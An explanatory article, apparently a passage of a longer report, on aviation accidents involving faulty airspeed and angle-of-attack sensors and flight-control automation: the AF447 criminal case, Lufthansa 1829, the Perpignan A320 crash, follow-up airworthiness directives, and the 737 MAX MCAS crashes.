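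The probes were already due for replacement. Air France crews had reported nine incidents of unreliable airspeed between May 2008 and March 2009, and the airline had repeatedly asked Airbus for a solution. Airbus first replied that a newer probe from the French company Thales was unlikely to help with ice crystals. In April 2009, after Thales ran further tests, Airbus told the airline that the newer probe seemed significantly better. Air France then decided to replace the probes on its whole A330 and A340 fleet. The first batch of new probes arrived six days before the accident, and the aircraft that crashed still had the old type.

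Better probes make the failure rarer but do not help a crew that still encounters it. To help such crews, the BEA suggested adding a visual stall warning and giving pilots more information about angle of attack and energy. It also questioned whether the flight director should reappear automatically, and suggested that a stall warning that never switches off might be better.

### The criminal case

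The crash also led to a long criminal case against Airbus and Air France. In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. It found that they had made some careless errors but that these had no certain causal link to the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

On 21 May 2026, after an appeal heard in 2025, the Paris Court of Appeal reversed the acquittal of Air France and Airbus and fined each €225,000, the maximum. It held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the deaths. Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports that the court thought the accident could have been prevented if the companies had dealt sooner with known risks, including probe icing and inadequate pilot training.

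The history of the probes and the unrealistic training exercise support the court's criticism. The word "solely" is harder to reconcile with the official investigation. AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the investigators' list of causes, which includes "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". However, a pilot's wrong input can help cause a crash even if the companies are to blame for failing to prepare him.

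Airbus plans to appeal the verdict, according to Al Jazeera's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026), and so does Air France, according to Statement's *Air France and Airbus Found Guilty over Fatal 2009 Rio Crash* (2026).

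## Lufthansa 1829: two frozen sensors outvote the third

On Lufthansa flight 1829, the flight computers did not detect that they were receiving bad data, and the stall protection lowered the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally. Five years earlier, the computers on Air France 447 had detected bad data and withdrawn that protection.

Lufthansa 1829, an A321 with 109 people aboard, left Bilbao for Munich in rain at 07:48 on 5 November 2014. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, the German accident investigation bureau, two of the aircraft's three angle-of-attack vanes froze as it climbed through 19,500 feet, where the air was at −35°C. The flight recorder shows one vane stuck at 4.2 degrees from 07:56 and another at 4.6 degrees from 07:57. Airbus's analysis gives 4.5 degrees for the frozen reading. These are ordinary angles for an airliner in flight, and the climb continued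 normally for several minutes.

At 08:03 the aircraft was near its cruising altitude of 31,000 feet and starting a gentle left turn. The captain saw that the alpha-prot band on his airspeed display, which shows where the stall protection begins, was rising unusually fast. The copilot, who was flying, reduced the rate of climb from 800 to 500 feet per minute to let the aircraft accelerate. Shortly afterwards he disconnected the autopilot and briefly pushed the stick forward.

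Over 15 seconds the copilot pulled the stick as far as three-quarters of the way back, but the nose kept dropping, from 4.5 degrees above the horizon to 3.5 below it, and the descent rate reached 4,000 feet per minute. About 45 seconds after disconnecting the autopilot, he said that the aircraft was hardly responding. The captain took over and pulled the stick all the way back, and the nose began to rise. By 08:05:20, 88 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft had lost about 4,000 feet and was flying level at 27,000 feet.

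### Why a constant reading became dangerous

The computers lower alpha-prot and alpha-max as the Mach number rises, because the stall angle falls. In a climb, the Mach number rises even at a constant indicated airspeed, because the air gets thinner and colder. When the vanes froze, their readings were still below alpha-prot. By the time the copilot disconnected the autopilot, at Mach 0.675, alpha-prot had fallen to 4.2 degrees, 0.3 degrees below the frozen reading.

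That was less than the full degree at which the autopilot disconnects by itself, so the protection took over only when the copilot disconnected the autopilot. If he had left it on, a further rise in speed could have caused the protection to take over a little later.

With the stick centred, the protection lowers the nose until the measured angle falls to alpha-prot. A frozen vane's reading never falls, so the computers keep lowering the nose. The aircraft picks up speed in the descent, which lowers alpha-prot further and strengthens the nose-down command. Letting the aircraft accelerate would have been the right response if it had really lost speed.

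A pilot can stop the nose from dropping only by commanding the angle that the frozen vanes are reporting. If the stick's effect between alpha-prot and alpha-max is proportional and the rest of the control law is ignored, the fraction of back stick needed is

*f* = (4.5° − alpha-prot) / (alpha-max − alpha-prot).

At Mach 0.675 alpha-max was 5.8 degrees, so *f* was about a fifth. After the aircraft levelled off at Mach 0.79, the captain had to hold the stick two-thirds of the way back. If the two limits were still 1.6 degrees apart, alpha-prot had fallen to about 3.4 degrees and alpha-max to about 5.0. If alpha-max had fallen another half a degree, the captain would have needed full back stick to stay level. According to *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0135R3* (2018), an order from the European aviation regulator EASA, even full back stick cannot stop the nose-down movement in the worst case.

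The protection also blocks nose-up trim, so the captain could not use trim to relieve the need to pull. The crew had to hold the stick back continuously for the next 54 minutes.

### How the working vane lost the vote

Each vane on an A321 feeds its own air data unit. The elevator aileron computers, which apply the stall protection, compare each of the three readings with their average and reject a unit whose reading is too far from it. Suppose two frozen vanes read 4.5 degrees and the working one reads 1.5. The average is 3.5, so the frozen vanes are off by 1 degree and the working vane by 2. When two vanes give the same reading, the third is always twice as far from the average, so the computers reject its unit first.

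Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* describes this rejection as part of the upset. The BFU puts it at 08:04:54, 62 seconds after the nose began to drop, so it cannot have caused the dive. The third vane had no influence on the dive even before that, because the computers use only the first two air data units to control the aircraft while both are available, and use the third only as a check.

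### Fifty-five minutes to find an override

The captain had more than 12,000 hours on this family of aircraft and the copilot more than 5,000. They checked their airspeed against the handbook values for that nose attitude and thrust and found it correct. The handbook had no procedure for their situation. They reset first one and then the other of the two flight augmentation computers, which calculate the speed limits on the display, but nothing changed. They then exchanged text messages with Lufthansa's maintenance staff.

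| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:11 | The aircraft automatically sends maintenance the readings of all three vanes |
| 08:24 | The crew describes the problem and asks whether it can reset both flight augmentation computers at once |
| 08:27 | Maintenance says yes, but adds that this will put the aircraft in alternate law |
| 08:31 | The crew reports the constant pull, the lack of trim and a fault message about the third vane |
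| 08:36 | On maintenance's advice, the crew switches off the third air data unit; nothing changes, so they switch it back on |
| 08:52 | Maintenance suggests that the first two vanes may be frozen, and that the crew could switch off both their air data units |
| 08:57 | Maintenance adds that switching off the second unit alone may be enough |
| 08:59 | The crew switches off the second unit; the aircraft enters alternate law and the pull is no longer necessary |
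| 09:49 | The aircraft lands in Munich |

The fault message was for the only working vane. Switching off that vane's air data unit had no effect because the elevator aileron computers had already rejected it. With that unit already rejected, the crew had to switch off only one more to leave the computers with a single source. The computers then changed to alternate law and dropped the stall protection, and automatic trim and the autopilot worked again.

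The crew needed alternate law, so the 08:27 reply already contained a possible solution. Nobody realised this at the time, although maintenance had received the three readings 16 minutes earlier.

The crew could spend 55 minutes on this because the captain could hold the aircraft level. Near the ground they would have had very little time. The aircraft lost 4,000 feet in the upset, so the same sequence would have ended in a crash if it had begun below that height. At 4,000 feet per minute, an aircraft falls 3,000 feet in 45 seconds, about as long as the copilot struggled with the controls before the captain took over.

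This failure is less likely near the ground, though. An airliner flying at 250 knots at low altitude is at about Mach 0.4, where alpha-prot is higher, so vanes frozen at a cruise angle should not trigger the protection. The 737 MAX had no such margin because its automatic trim could act on a single faulty vane shortly after takeoff.

### Perpignan: a protection that did not act

Six years earlier, two vanes had frozen on an A320 near Perpignan, in southern France, and the stall protection did not activate when the crew expected it to. XL Airways Germany was about to return the aircraft to its owner, Air New Zealand, and the lease required a check flight. On 27 November 2008, two XL Airways pilots took it up with an Air New Zealand pilot in the cockpit and four other people aboard.

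Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering the vanes properly, and water got into at least two of the sensors. The Flight Safety Foundation explains that heaters warm the external vanes but not the inside of the sensor bodies. The water froze at about 32,000 feet. The accident report, as quoted by Albright, gives the stuck readings as 4.2 and 3.8 degrees.

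One of the checks was to slow down until the stall protection took over. Airbus's manual for such flights specifies 14,000 feet for this check, but air traffic control had refused the crew's request for manoeuvres, and the crew were improvising. The captain first suggested postponing or skipping the check, then did it at about 3,000 feet during the approach.

The protection should have kept the aircraft from flying slower than 107 knots, but it did nothing because the two frozen vanes were still reporting a cruise angle. Seven seconds later, with the aircraft at 99 knots and its nose almost 19 degrees up, the third vane, which was still working, triggered the stall warning.

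The airspeed display did not help the pilots because, with the vanes frozen, the limit speeds it showed changed in proportion to the aircraft's own speed. They fell as the aircraft slowed, so it never reached them. The same effect probably explains why the band on the Lufthansa captain's display rose so quickly as his aircraft accelerated.

The XL Airways captain applied full thrust and pushed the stick forward, as pilots learn to do. But the automatic trim had already moved the stabilizer fully nose-up, and the thrust pitched the nose up as well. As the aircraft rolled and pitched, its airspeed readings diverged and the computers switched to direct law, in which the pilot has to trim by hand. The display showed a message about this, but nobody acted on it. The aircraft hit the sea about a minute after the first stall warning, killing all seven people aboard.

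In both cases the frozen vanes showed an angle of around 4 degrees, which was too high at Mach 0.675 on the Lufthansa flight and far too low near the stall at Perpignan. The comparison doesn't support either side of the debate over hard limits, because an override would have helped the Lufthansa pilots but there was nothing to override at Perpignan. The Perpignan crew got into danger because they deliberately flew close to a stall at low height, relying on a protection they had not yet shown to be working.

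### One cause, several vanes

Washing was one of several ways vanes could fail together. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2012-0236R1* (2012) describes another, which Airbus discovered when two new aircraft gave inaccurate angle-of-attack readings on test flights. Thales, which made the sensors, had left machining oil inside some of them. The oil thickened in the cold and could slow several vanes at once.

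In November 2012 EASA ordered airlines to mount the A320 family's vanes on new conical plates, which were supposed to protect them better from ice crystals. It withdrew the order five weeks later, after all the vanes on an A330 with similar plates had become blocked during a climb and the stall protection had activated as the Mach number rose. Investigators suspected the plates, so the change meant to protect the vanes may have created another way for them all to fail at once.

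EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2012-0264-E* (2012) required A320-family aircraft with conical plates to carry a new emergency procedure, and a similar order covered the A330 and A340. The procedure, Airbus' *AOA Blocked* (2012), lists signs of frozen vanes. One is an alpha-prot band that moves rapidly by more than 30 knots during a turn or a change of pitch while the autopilot is on. The crew then had to avoid increasing speed, level off when they reached a safe altitude and switch off two of the three air data units. After that they were not to climb or speed up, since either would raise the Mach number.

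EASA gave airlines five months from February 2013 to put flat plates back on the aircraft, and once they had, they had to delete this procedure from the flight manual. The Lufthansa aircraft probably had flat plates by November 2014, which would explain why its crew found no procedure. The crew had seen a similar sign, a band rising unusually fast around the time of a turn, but the BFU does not report by how many knots it moved.

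EASA had tied the procedure to the suspected cause. But the flight computers would accept readings from two vanes stuck at the same angle, whatever the cause. When the manufacturer of the Lufthansa sensors examined them with the BFU present, it found no contamination, damage or defect that explained the blockage.

EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2014-0103* (2014) reports that a mistake in the Airbus instructions for returning to flat plates led to several incorrect installations on A330s and A340s, which slightly altered the measured angle of attack.

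### The 2014 directives

On 8 December 2014 Airbus sent operators a new procedure, and EASA (2014) made it mandatory the next day. It applied to every A320-family aircraft, whatever plates it had, and airlines had to brief their crews before the next flight.

The FAA's (2015) matching order for the A330 and A340 reduces the signs to two. If the alpha-prot band permanently hides the marker for the lowest selectable speed in steady, wings-level flight, the crew switches off two air data units. They do the same immediately if the speed is above that marker but the nose keeps dropping even when the pilot pulls back.

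The procedure lets the crew override the protection by making the computers treat the aircraft as if two air data units had failed. With it, the crew of Lufthansa 1829 would have had to flip two switches instead of searching for a solution for 55 minutes. But the pilots still have to recognise the problem, and they lose other protections along with the faulty one. According to the order, the stall warning and the low-speed marker may also be false afterwards, presumably because the remaining unit may have a frozen vane.

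### New vanes and better monitoring

EASA decided in 2015 that the vanes also had to be replaced. UTC Aerospace Systems had made all three on the Lufthansa A321. EASA judged that certain sensors from that company and from an older French make were more susceptible to bad conditions than a newer Thales sensor, which was designed to work better in heavy rain. Airlines had 4 to 22 months to replace them, depending on the aircraft and sensor type.

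On aircraft with UTC sensors, only the captain's and copilot's sensors had to be replaced. The standby sensor could still come from UTC, so a single fault in design or manufacture was less likely to affect all three. But the captain's and copilot's sensors were still the same type, and the control laws use the readings from those two.

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2016) dealt with the weakness in the vote more directly by requiring new monitoring software that better detects blocked vanes, including several at once. It applied to 940 US-registered aircraft, at a cost of about $7,500 each. Operators had five months to install the software on A318s and A321s with UTC sensors in all three positions, and 25 months for the other aircraft.

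The FAA does not explain how the monitoring works. One possible method is to look for readings that never change, because a working vane moves with every gust and manoeuvre. The Lufthansa aircraft's first vane had shown the same angle for more than seven minutes before the upset. This check would not require most of the vanes to be right.

In March 2018 EASA let airlines remove the emergency procedure from aircraft that had suitable monitoring software and approved Thales vanes for both pilots. This was better justified than the removal in 2013, because the software no longer relied on the vanes failing one at a time. But if a fault got past the new monitoring, the crew might again have no procedure for it in the manual.

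Since 2020, Airbus has also been upgrading the A320 and A330 so that the autopilot can stay engaged through some sensor failures, as it can on the newer A350. The upgraded aircraft keep more protections and alerts in alternate law, and can calculate a backup speed from angle of attack, weight and load factor if the airspeed probes fail.

These upgrades address the abrupt handover that confused the crew of Air France 447, but they could make a case like Lufthansa 1829 harder to resolve. The backup speed would be wrong if the vanes were frozen. Switching off air data units worked on the Lufthansa flight because it put the aircraft into alternate law, which removed the stall protection. If more protection remains in alternate law, the crew may need a different way to turn it off, and Airbus's description does not include one.

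Crews also have more to learn about these systems. On 28 May 2023, the nose cone of an Air France A350 flying from Osaka collapsed and the aircraft's airspeed readings became unreliable. Aviation Week's *Bird Strike Damage Led To Air France A350 Airspeed Incident, BEA Says* reports that investigators blamed poor maintenance after a bird strike. They found that good teamwork had kept safety margins large, even though the pilots did not fully understand some of the aircraft's advanced systems.

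## The 737 MAX accidents: automatic trim driven by one faulty sensor

On the Boeing 737 MAX, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the horizontal stabilizer nose-down on the reading of a single angle-of-attack (AOA) vane, and could do so again each time the pilots trimmed against it. One faulty vane could therefore trigger it, whereas two of the three vanes on Lufthansa 1829 had to freeze before the flight computers pushed the nose down. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

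### Why Boeing added MCAS

The 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner designed in the 1960s. Its control column moves the elevators through cables and hydraulics, with no flight computer in between. A stick shaker warns the pilot of a stall but doesn't prevent the pilot from continuing to pull back on the column.

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. At a high AOA, the engine casings produce lift ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, which helps to raise the nose. A pilot tightening a turn or nearing a stall therefore needs less additional pull on the controls than in an older 737. US design rules don't allow this force to become so light that the pilot risks overcontrolling.

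Boeing's remedy trimmed the stabilizer nose-down when the angle of attack became high, so that the pilot had to keep pulling harder. The aim was to make the MAX handle like its predecessors, according to *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019).

MCAS moved the stabilizer by a calculated amount and then stopped, without enforcing an AOA limit, and a determined pilot could still stall the aircraft. Euronews (2019), like many news outlets, called it an anti-stall system, but it was not envelope protection in the Airbus sense. An Airbus in normal law holds the AOA below a limit for as long as the pilot pulls. When the sensor worked, MCAS acted much like a soft limit because the column got heavier near the stall, but a faulty sensor could cause MCAS to make the column too heavy to hold in level flight.

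### One vane at a time

KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on Lion Air 610, describes the original MCAS logic. The MAX has an AOA vane on each side of the nose and two flight control computers, each of which reads the vane on its own side. Only one computer ran MCAS on any given flight. The left one ran it on the first flight after power-up, and the two then alternated. A faulty left vane could therefore trigger MCAS on one flight but not on the next.

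MCAS activated only when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the AOA reading passed a threshold that depended on the Mach number. Airline crews seldom fly in those conditions, so with working sensors most would never have noticed it. When it activated, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees, then moved it back to its starting position once the AOA had fallen far enough. If the reading stayed falsely high, MCAS did not move the stabilizer back.

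Pilots could stop or reverse MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but this also reset it. If the AOA reading was still high five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS calculated a new movement and began again. The designers had assumed that pilots would first trim all the way back to neutral, and that each new movement would therefore start from a safe position.

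Because of this reset, briefly pressing the trim switches could make the problem worse. By the KNKT's description, a pilot who left the switches alone would have faced one movement of up to 2.5 degrees, while pressing them for a second recovered a little trim but was followed by a second movement on top of the first.

The FAA (2022) listed the single sensor, the repeated commands after a reset, and the amount of trim as separate safety issues. Boeing addressed all three in new software.

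### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

When Boeing first assessed the hazards of MCAS in late 2012, the function could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing decided that the aircraft also needed better stall behaviour in wings-level flight at low Mach numbers. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low Mach numbers, decreasing to 0.65 degrees at high Mach numbers, where a smaller movement has the same effect.

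The original limit of 0.6 degrees was about as much as a pilot's trim switches produce in three seconds, and close to the mistrim that Part 25 requires manufacturers to test. The new limit was four times as large. An airliner trimmed for a normal climb may have 5 or 6 degrees of nose-down stabilizer travel left, which the first version would have used up in about nine unopposed activations and the second in two or three.

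Boeing's pilots tested the larger movement in a simulator at low Mach number and rated the hazard as minor. The rating for an unwanted activation anywhere in the flight envelope remained "major", two classes below catastrophic. The rule that no single failure may be catastrophic therefore did not apply, and the system could rely on one vane. The rating depended on how quickly Boeing expected pilots to respond.

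### How the movements add up

A cockpit scale shows the stabilizer's position in units of one degree. Lower numbers mean more nose-down trim, and 0 is the nose-down limit. The flight recorders from the two crashes show that MCAS moved the stabilizer at about 0.27 units per second, while the pilots' electric trim moved it back at about 0.2 with the flaps up. Pilots therefore needed about 1.35 seconds to undo each second of MCAS trim, and 12.5 seconds to undo a full activation of 2.5 units.

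The table starts from 5.4 units, the stabilizer position on Lion Air 610 just before its final dive. It assumes that MCAS moves the stabilizer the full 2.5 units each time unless the stabilizer reaches the end of its travel, and that the pilot trims only after MCAS has finished.

| Nose-up trim after each activation | Net change per cycle | Position at the end of the third activation |
|---|---|---|
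| 1 second | −2.3 units | 0 |
| 3 seconds | −1.9 units | 0 |
| 6 seconds | −1.3 units | 0.3 |
| 9 seconds | −0.7 units | 1.5 |
| 12.5 seconds | None | 2.9 |

If the pilot trims for three seconds in response to each MCAS activation, the stabilizer reaches the end of its travel about 40 seconds after the first activation begins. The pilot may think three seconds is enough because the column gets lighter. Interrupting MCAS early is much better. If the pilot presses the trim switches two seconds after it starts, less than three seconds of trimming cancels its effect.

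### Why pulling back did not stop it

Every 737 has column switches that stop the stabilizer from trimming against the pilot. If the automatic trim runs nose-down and the pilot pulls the column back, the switches cut the signal to the trim motor. A pilot who feels the nose drop will naturally pull back, which stops the faulty trim.

MCAS could not work if pulling back on the column stopped the trim, because it was designed to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling. Boeing therefore changed the switching on the first officer's side so that pulling back no longer stopped the trim while MCAS was active. The pull still moved the elevator, but the stabilizer kept moving against it. Boeing wanted pilots to have final authority, but this change removed one way of exercising it while MCAS was active.

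The pilots still had two guarded cutout switches on the centre pedestal. Moving either one to "cutout" removed power from the trim motor, which stopped MCAS for good but also disabled the pilots' electric trim. They then had to move the stabilizer by hand with a large wheel beside each seat. Extending the flaps or engaging the autopilot would also have stopped MCAS, though only a crew that knew how MCAS worked would have tried either for that reason.

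Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* recounts that few pilots had heard of MCAS before the first crash. They could recognise only its effects. A false AOA reading set off the stick shaker and distorted the speed and altitude readings on the same side, because the air data unit uses the AOA to correct both. The crew therefore had several other warnings to deal with before MCAS moved the stabilizer.

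An "AOA DISAGREE" alert would have pointed to the cause. Boeing intended every MAX to show it when the two vanes differed by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds, but a software error made it work only on aircraft with an optional AOA gauge, which about 20% of airlines had bought and Lion Air had not. Boeing found the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and planned to correct it in 2020. It isn't clear that the alert would have saved either flight, because its checklist contained only a warning that speed and altitude might be wrong, with no action for the crew to take.

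### The flight from Denpasar

Lion Air's aircraft was less than three months old. From 26 October 2018, warning flags repeatedly replaced the speed and altitude on the captain's display. Laboratory tests after the crash found a broken circuit in the left angle-of-attack sensor. The sensor worked only when it was warmer than about 60°C. The flags probably appeared because the air data unit had detected that the signal was invalid and stopped using it.

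On 28 October engineers in Denpasar, on the island of Bali, replaced the sensor. The replacement had come off another airline's 737 the year before, and Xtra Aerospace, a workshop in Florida, had repaired it. It read about 21 degrees too high. At one moment on the accident flight, the left vane showed 18 degrees and the right one −3. Unlike the frozen vanes on Lufthansa 1829, the faulty sensor still moved with the airflow, so a check for readings that never change would have missed the error.

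The repair had therefore replaced a fault that the computers could detect with one that they could not. The maintenance manual required a test after installation. The engineer did not have the recommended test equipment, so he used a permitted alternative, but he did not record the readings. He later gave investigators photographs of the work. The KNKT found that one was taken before the sensor had arrived and that others showed a different aircraft.

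That evening the aircraft took off for Jakarta with 182 passengers. The captain's stick shaker started as the aircraft left the ground and continued for the whole flight, about 96 minutes. At about 400 feet the captain saw a warning that the two airspeeds disagreed. He gave control to the first officer, compared both displays with the standby instrument and concluded that his own was wrong.

An off-duty first officer from the same airline group was also in the cockpit. While the captain was reaching for the checklist, this third pilot told him that the aircraft was diving. The flight's first officer said the column was heavy. The captain told him to trim, then noticed that the stabilizer trimmed nose-down again a few seconds after each correction. After three of these movements, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold.

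The captain treated the movements as a runaway stabilizer, a fault for which 737 pilots memorize a procedure, and turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches. A few minutes later he turned it back on. The nose-down movement returned almost at once, so he turned the electric trim off again, and the crew trimmed by hand all the way to Jakarta.

The crew had stopped MCAS without knowing that it existed, which is the best evidence for Boeing's view that pilots could handle the fault with an existing procedure. But this crew had unusual advantages. The captain already knew about the replaced sensor, the first officer had good instruments, and a third pilot could watch the flight path while the other two were busy.

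The crew then continued to Jakarta with the stick shaker running, because none of the three checklists they had used included an instruction to land at the nearest airport. The KNKT called this decision highly unusual. Boeing had records of 27 such stick-shaker events on 737s between 2001 and 2018, and the crew continued to the destination in only five of them, including this one.

In the maintenance log, the captain reported the disagreeing speeds and altitudes and a warning light for the elevator's artificial feel system. He left out the stick shaker, the runaway stabilizer and the cutout switches, which someone had moved back to normal after landing. Engineers in Jakarta flushed the air pressure lines, cleaned an electrical connector and released the aircraft at 02:30. In a separate safety report, the captain did mention that the automatic trim had run in the wrong direction. The airline's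 safety department acknowledged that report at about 08:30, two hours after the aircraft had crashed on its next flight.

### Lion Air 610

The aircraft took off from Jakarta at 06:20 on 29 October. The captain had about 6,000 flying hours and the first officer about 5,200. As on the previous flight, the captain's stick shaker started at lift-off and the two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. This time the captain, whose display showed the false readings, continued to fly the aircraft himself.

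At 06:22:33 the flaps finished retracting and the automatic trim ran nose-down for about ten seconds, from 6.1 to 3.8 units, and the aircraft lost about 600 feet. The captain called for some flap and trimmed back. Extending the flaps switched MCAS off. The automatic trim soon ran nose-down again for eight seconds, but for almost two and a half minutes after that it moved only for a second or two at a time. The crew then raised the flaps again. The cockpit recorder captured no discussion of this, and it seems neither pilot had connected the flaps with the trim.

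MCAS started again at 06:25:27 and activated 21 times in the next five minutes. The captain usually interrupted it after a few seconds and trimmed back. According to the KNKT's timings, MCAS ran for about 96 seconds in total and the crew trimmed nose-up for about 122. That ratio is close to the 1.35 needed to cancel the MCAS trim, and the aircraft stayed near 5,000 feet.

Neither pilot dealt with the cause. At 06:21:37 the captain had asked for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed, and the first officer had not responded. The first officer later spent over a minute looking for the written checklist, which did not deal with the trim, and read it aloud while MCAS was activating. He was also answering a controller who kept assigning new headings. The captain asked a flight attendant to fetch an engineer travelling on board.

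At 06:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. *What The Lion Air Report Tells Us About MAX* (Grams Luftfartsblogg, 2019) notes that the captain did not mention the heavy controls or the repeated trimming they needed. The stabilizer was at 5.4 units when the next activation began.

| Activation began | MCAS ran for | First officer then trimmed for | Lowest position | Pull on the column |
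|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:31:00 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 units | Not given |
| 06:31:15 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 2.9 units | 65 pounds |
| 06:31:27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 units | 82 pounds |
| 06:31:43 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 units | 93 pounds |

MCAS ran for 23 seconds. Cancelling its effect would have taken about 31 seconds of trimming, but the first officer trimmed for only 10. He was pulling with 93 pounds (42 kilograms) of force as the aircraft passed about 3,500 feet, descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute. Under US rules for normal handling, a pilot using both hands should never need to pull with more than 75 pounds (34 kilograms), even briefly. The first officer told the captain that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was talking to the controller, answered that it was OK. The recording ended at 06:31:54, a minute after the first officer had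 said that he had control.

The first officer's training records give some reason to doubt his flying. In 2016 an instructor noted that he had difficulty controlling the aircraft by hand, and in 2017 another wrote that he misunderstood the principle of stall recovery. But he was also taking over a task that nobody had described to him. The captain had probably been correcting the trim by habit without noticing how much, since he handed over the aircraft in the middle of it to talk to the controller.

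Unlike the previous evening's crew, the pilots never used the cutout switches. This may be partly because pilots expect a runaway stabilizer to move continuously, whereas this one stopped whenever the captain pressed his trim switches and stayed still for five seconds afterwards. Older 737s also trim themselves in short bursts during a climb, so a moving trim wheel was not alarming in itself.

### What pilots learned after the first crash

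In November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency order on the 737 MAX, warning that a single false AOA reading could cause repeated nose-down trim commands, leading to a large loss of height and possibly a crash. Other regulators, including Ethiopia's, adopted the order. Boeing gave pilots written instructions on how to respond, but Aviation Week reports that the regulators did not require formal training.

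Ethiopian Airlines' records show that it added the order to its flight manual, so its pilots had more information than Lion Air's had been given. They knew that the trim could run away repeatedly and that the remedy was to use the cutout switches, but they had not practised the sequence in a simulator with the stick shaker running and the displays showing different readings.

### Ethiopian 302

The *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), by Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB), reconstructs the Ethiopian flight, which lasted about five minutes. The captain was 29 and had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX. The first officer was 25 and had 361 hours in total.

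Both vanes worked normally on the runway. Just after lift-off, the left one jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one showed about 15. The captain's stick shaker started, and his instruments began to show speeds and altitudes that were too low. Four seconds after the jump, a warning light came on for the anti-icing system, which includes the heater in the vane.

The captain tried three times to engage the autopilot, and it engaged on the third attempt, at about 1,000 feet above the ground. The autopilot was also using false data. The computers had calculated a minimum speed higher than the aircraft's actual speed, so the autopilot lowered the nose to accelerate. It disconnected after 32 seconds, with the aircraft descending. Meanwhile, the captain had called for the flaps to be retracted. Once they were fully up, all the conditions for MCAS to activate were met.

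| Seconds after MCAS first activated | Event | Stabilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | MCAS runs; the captain pulls with about 90 pounds | 4.6 to 2.1 units |
| 14 | The captain trims nose-up for 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 22 | MCAS runs again until the captain's trim stops it | About 0.5 |
| 28–37 | The captain trims nose-up for 9 seconds | Back to 2.3 |
| 38 | At the first officer's suggestion, the crew uses the cutout switches, at 332 knots | 2.3 |
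| 43 | MCAS commands more trim, but the stabilizer does not move | 2.3 |
| 81 | The overspeed warning starts at 340 knots and continues to the end | 2.3 |
| 107–116 | The first officer tries the manual wheel and says it is not working | 2.3 |
| About 190 | The crew restores electric trim and makes two short nose-up inputs | 2.3 |
| 201–206 | MCAS runs again | 1.0 |
| 224 | The recordings end | |

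The crew used the cutout switches 38 seconds after MCAS first acted. They had recognised the fault and applied the right remedy quickly, but the stabilizer was still 2.3 units further nose-down than before MCAS started. About 11 more seconds of electric trim would have returned it to its earlier position. Switching off the trim motor first stopped MCAS from moving the stabilizer further nose-down, but it also left the crew without electric trim, the easiest way to reverse the movement MCAS had already caused.

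The pilots then had to keep pulling on the column to hold the nose up. For two and a half minutes, the pull averaged 94 pounds (43 kilograms). The rules allow 75 pounds for a short time and 10 pounds for longer periods. The aircraft climbed when both pilots pulled and descended when only one did.

The manual wheel should have solved this problem, but the air load on the stabilizer made it hard to turn. The wheel turns a screw that tilts the whole stabilizer against that load. The load increases with the square of the speed, so it was about twice as large at 340 knots as it would have been at 240. Pulling on the column also makes the wheel harder to turn, because the raised elevator pushes down on the back of the stabilizer, behind its pivot, and resists the movement the pilot wants. A crew can relieve that extra load by letting the column go forward for a moment, but the nose then drops,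 and this crew had been only about 1,500 feet above the airport when they cut off the trim.

The speed was so high because the engines had stayed close to takeoff power throughout. The automatic throttle had stopped receiving valid commands after the computers detected that the left and right airspeeds disagreed. The pilots received no explicit alert about this and did not reduce thrust themselves. Just before the crew restored the electric trim, the captain's display showed 344 knots and the first officer's showed 367, while the stick shaker warned of a stall and a separate alert warned of an overspeed.

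After more than two minutes the captain said "Put them up", and a click on the recording suggests that the crew moved the cutout switches back to normal. He probably wanted the electric trim because the trim wheel would not turn. The crew then had about ten seconds before MCAS could act. In that time they tried again to engage the autopilot and made two brief trim inputs, which left the stabilizer where it was. MCAS could not have acted while they held the trim switch, and a long press might have restored the trim if the motor could still move the stabilizer at that speed.

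Five seconds after the second input, MCAS moved the stabilizer another 1.3 units nose-down. At about the same time, the force of the pilots' pull dropped from 100 pounds to 78. The nose fell from just above the horizon to almost 8 degrees below it in 3.5 seconds. Pulling harder no longer helped, though the EAIB gives the peak force as 180 pounds in one place and 110 in another. At the end, the aircraft was diving at more than 40 degrees and about 500 knots.

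### The dispute over the Ethiopian report

The EAIB published its final report in December 2022. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the probable cause as repeated, uncommanded nose-down inputs from MCAS, triggered by a false AOA reading, and calls the activation "unrecoverable".

The American and French investigators had taken part in the inquiry, and both objected to its report. The NTSB (2022) published its comments because the EAIB had left them out. A week later the French BEA also asked the Ethiopians to amend the report, according to AIN's *French BEA Concurs with NTSB on Gaps in ET Max Crash Report* (2023). Neither agency denied that MCAS had played a part in the crash.

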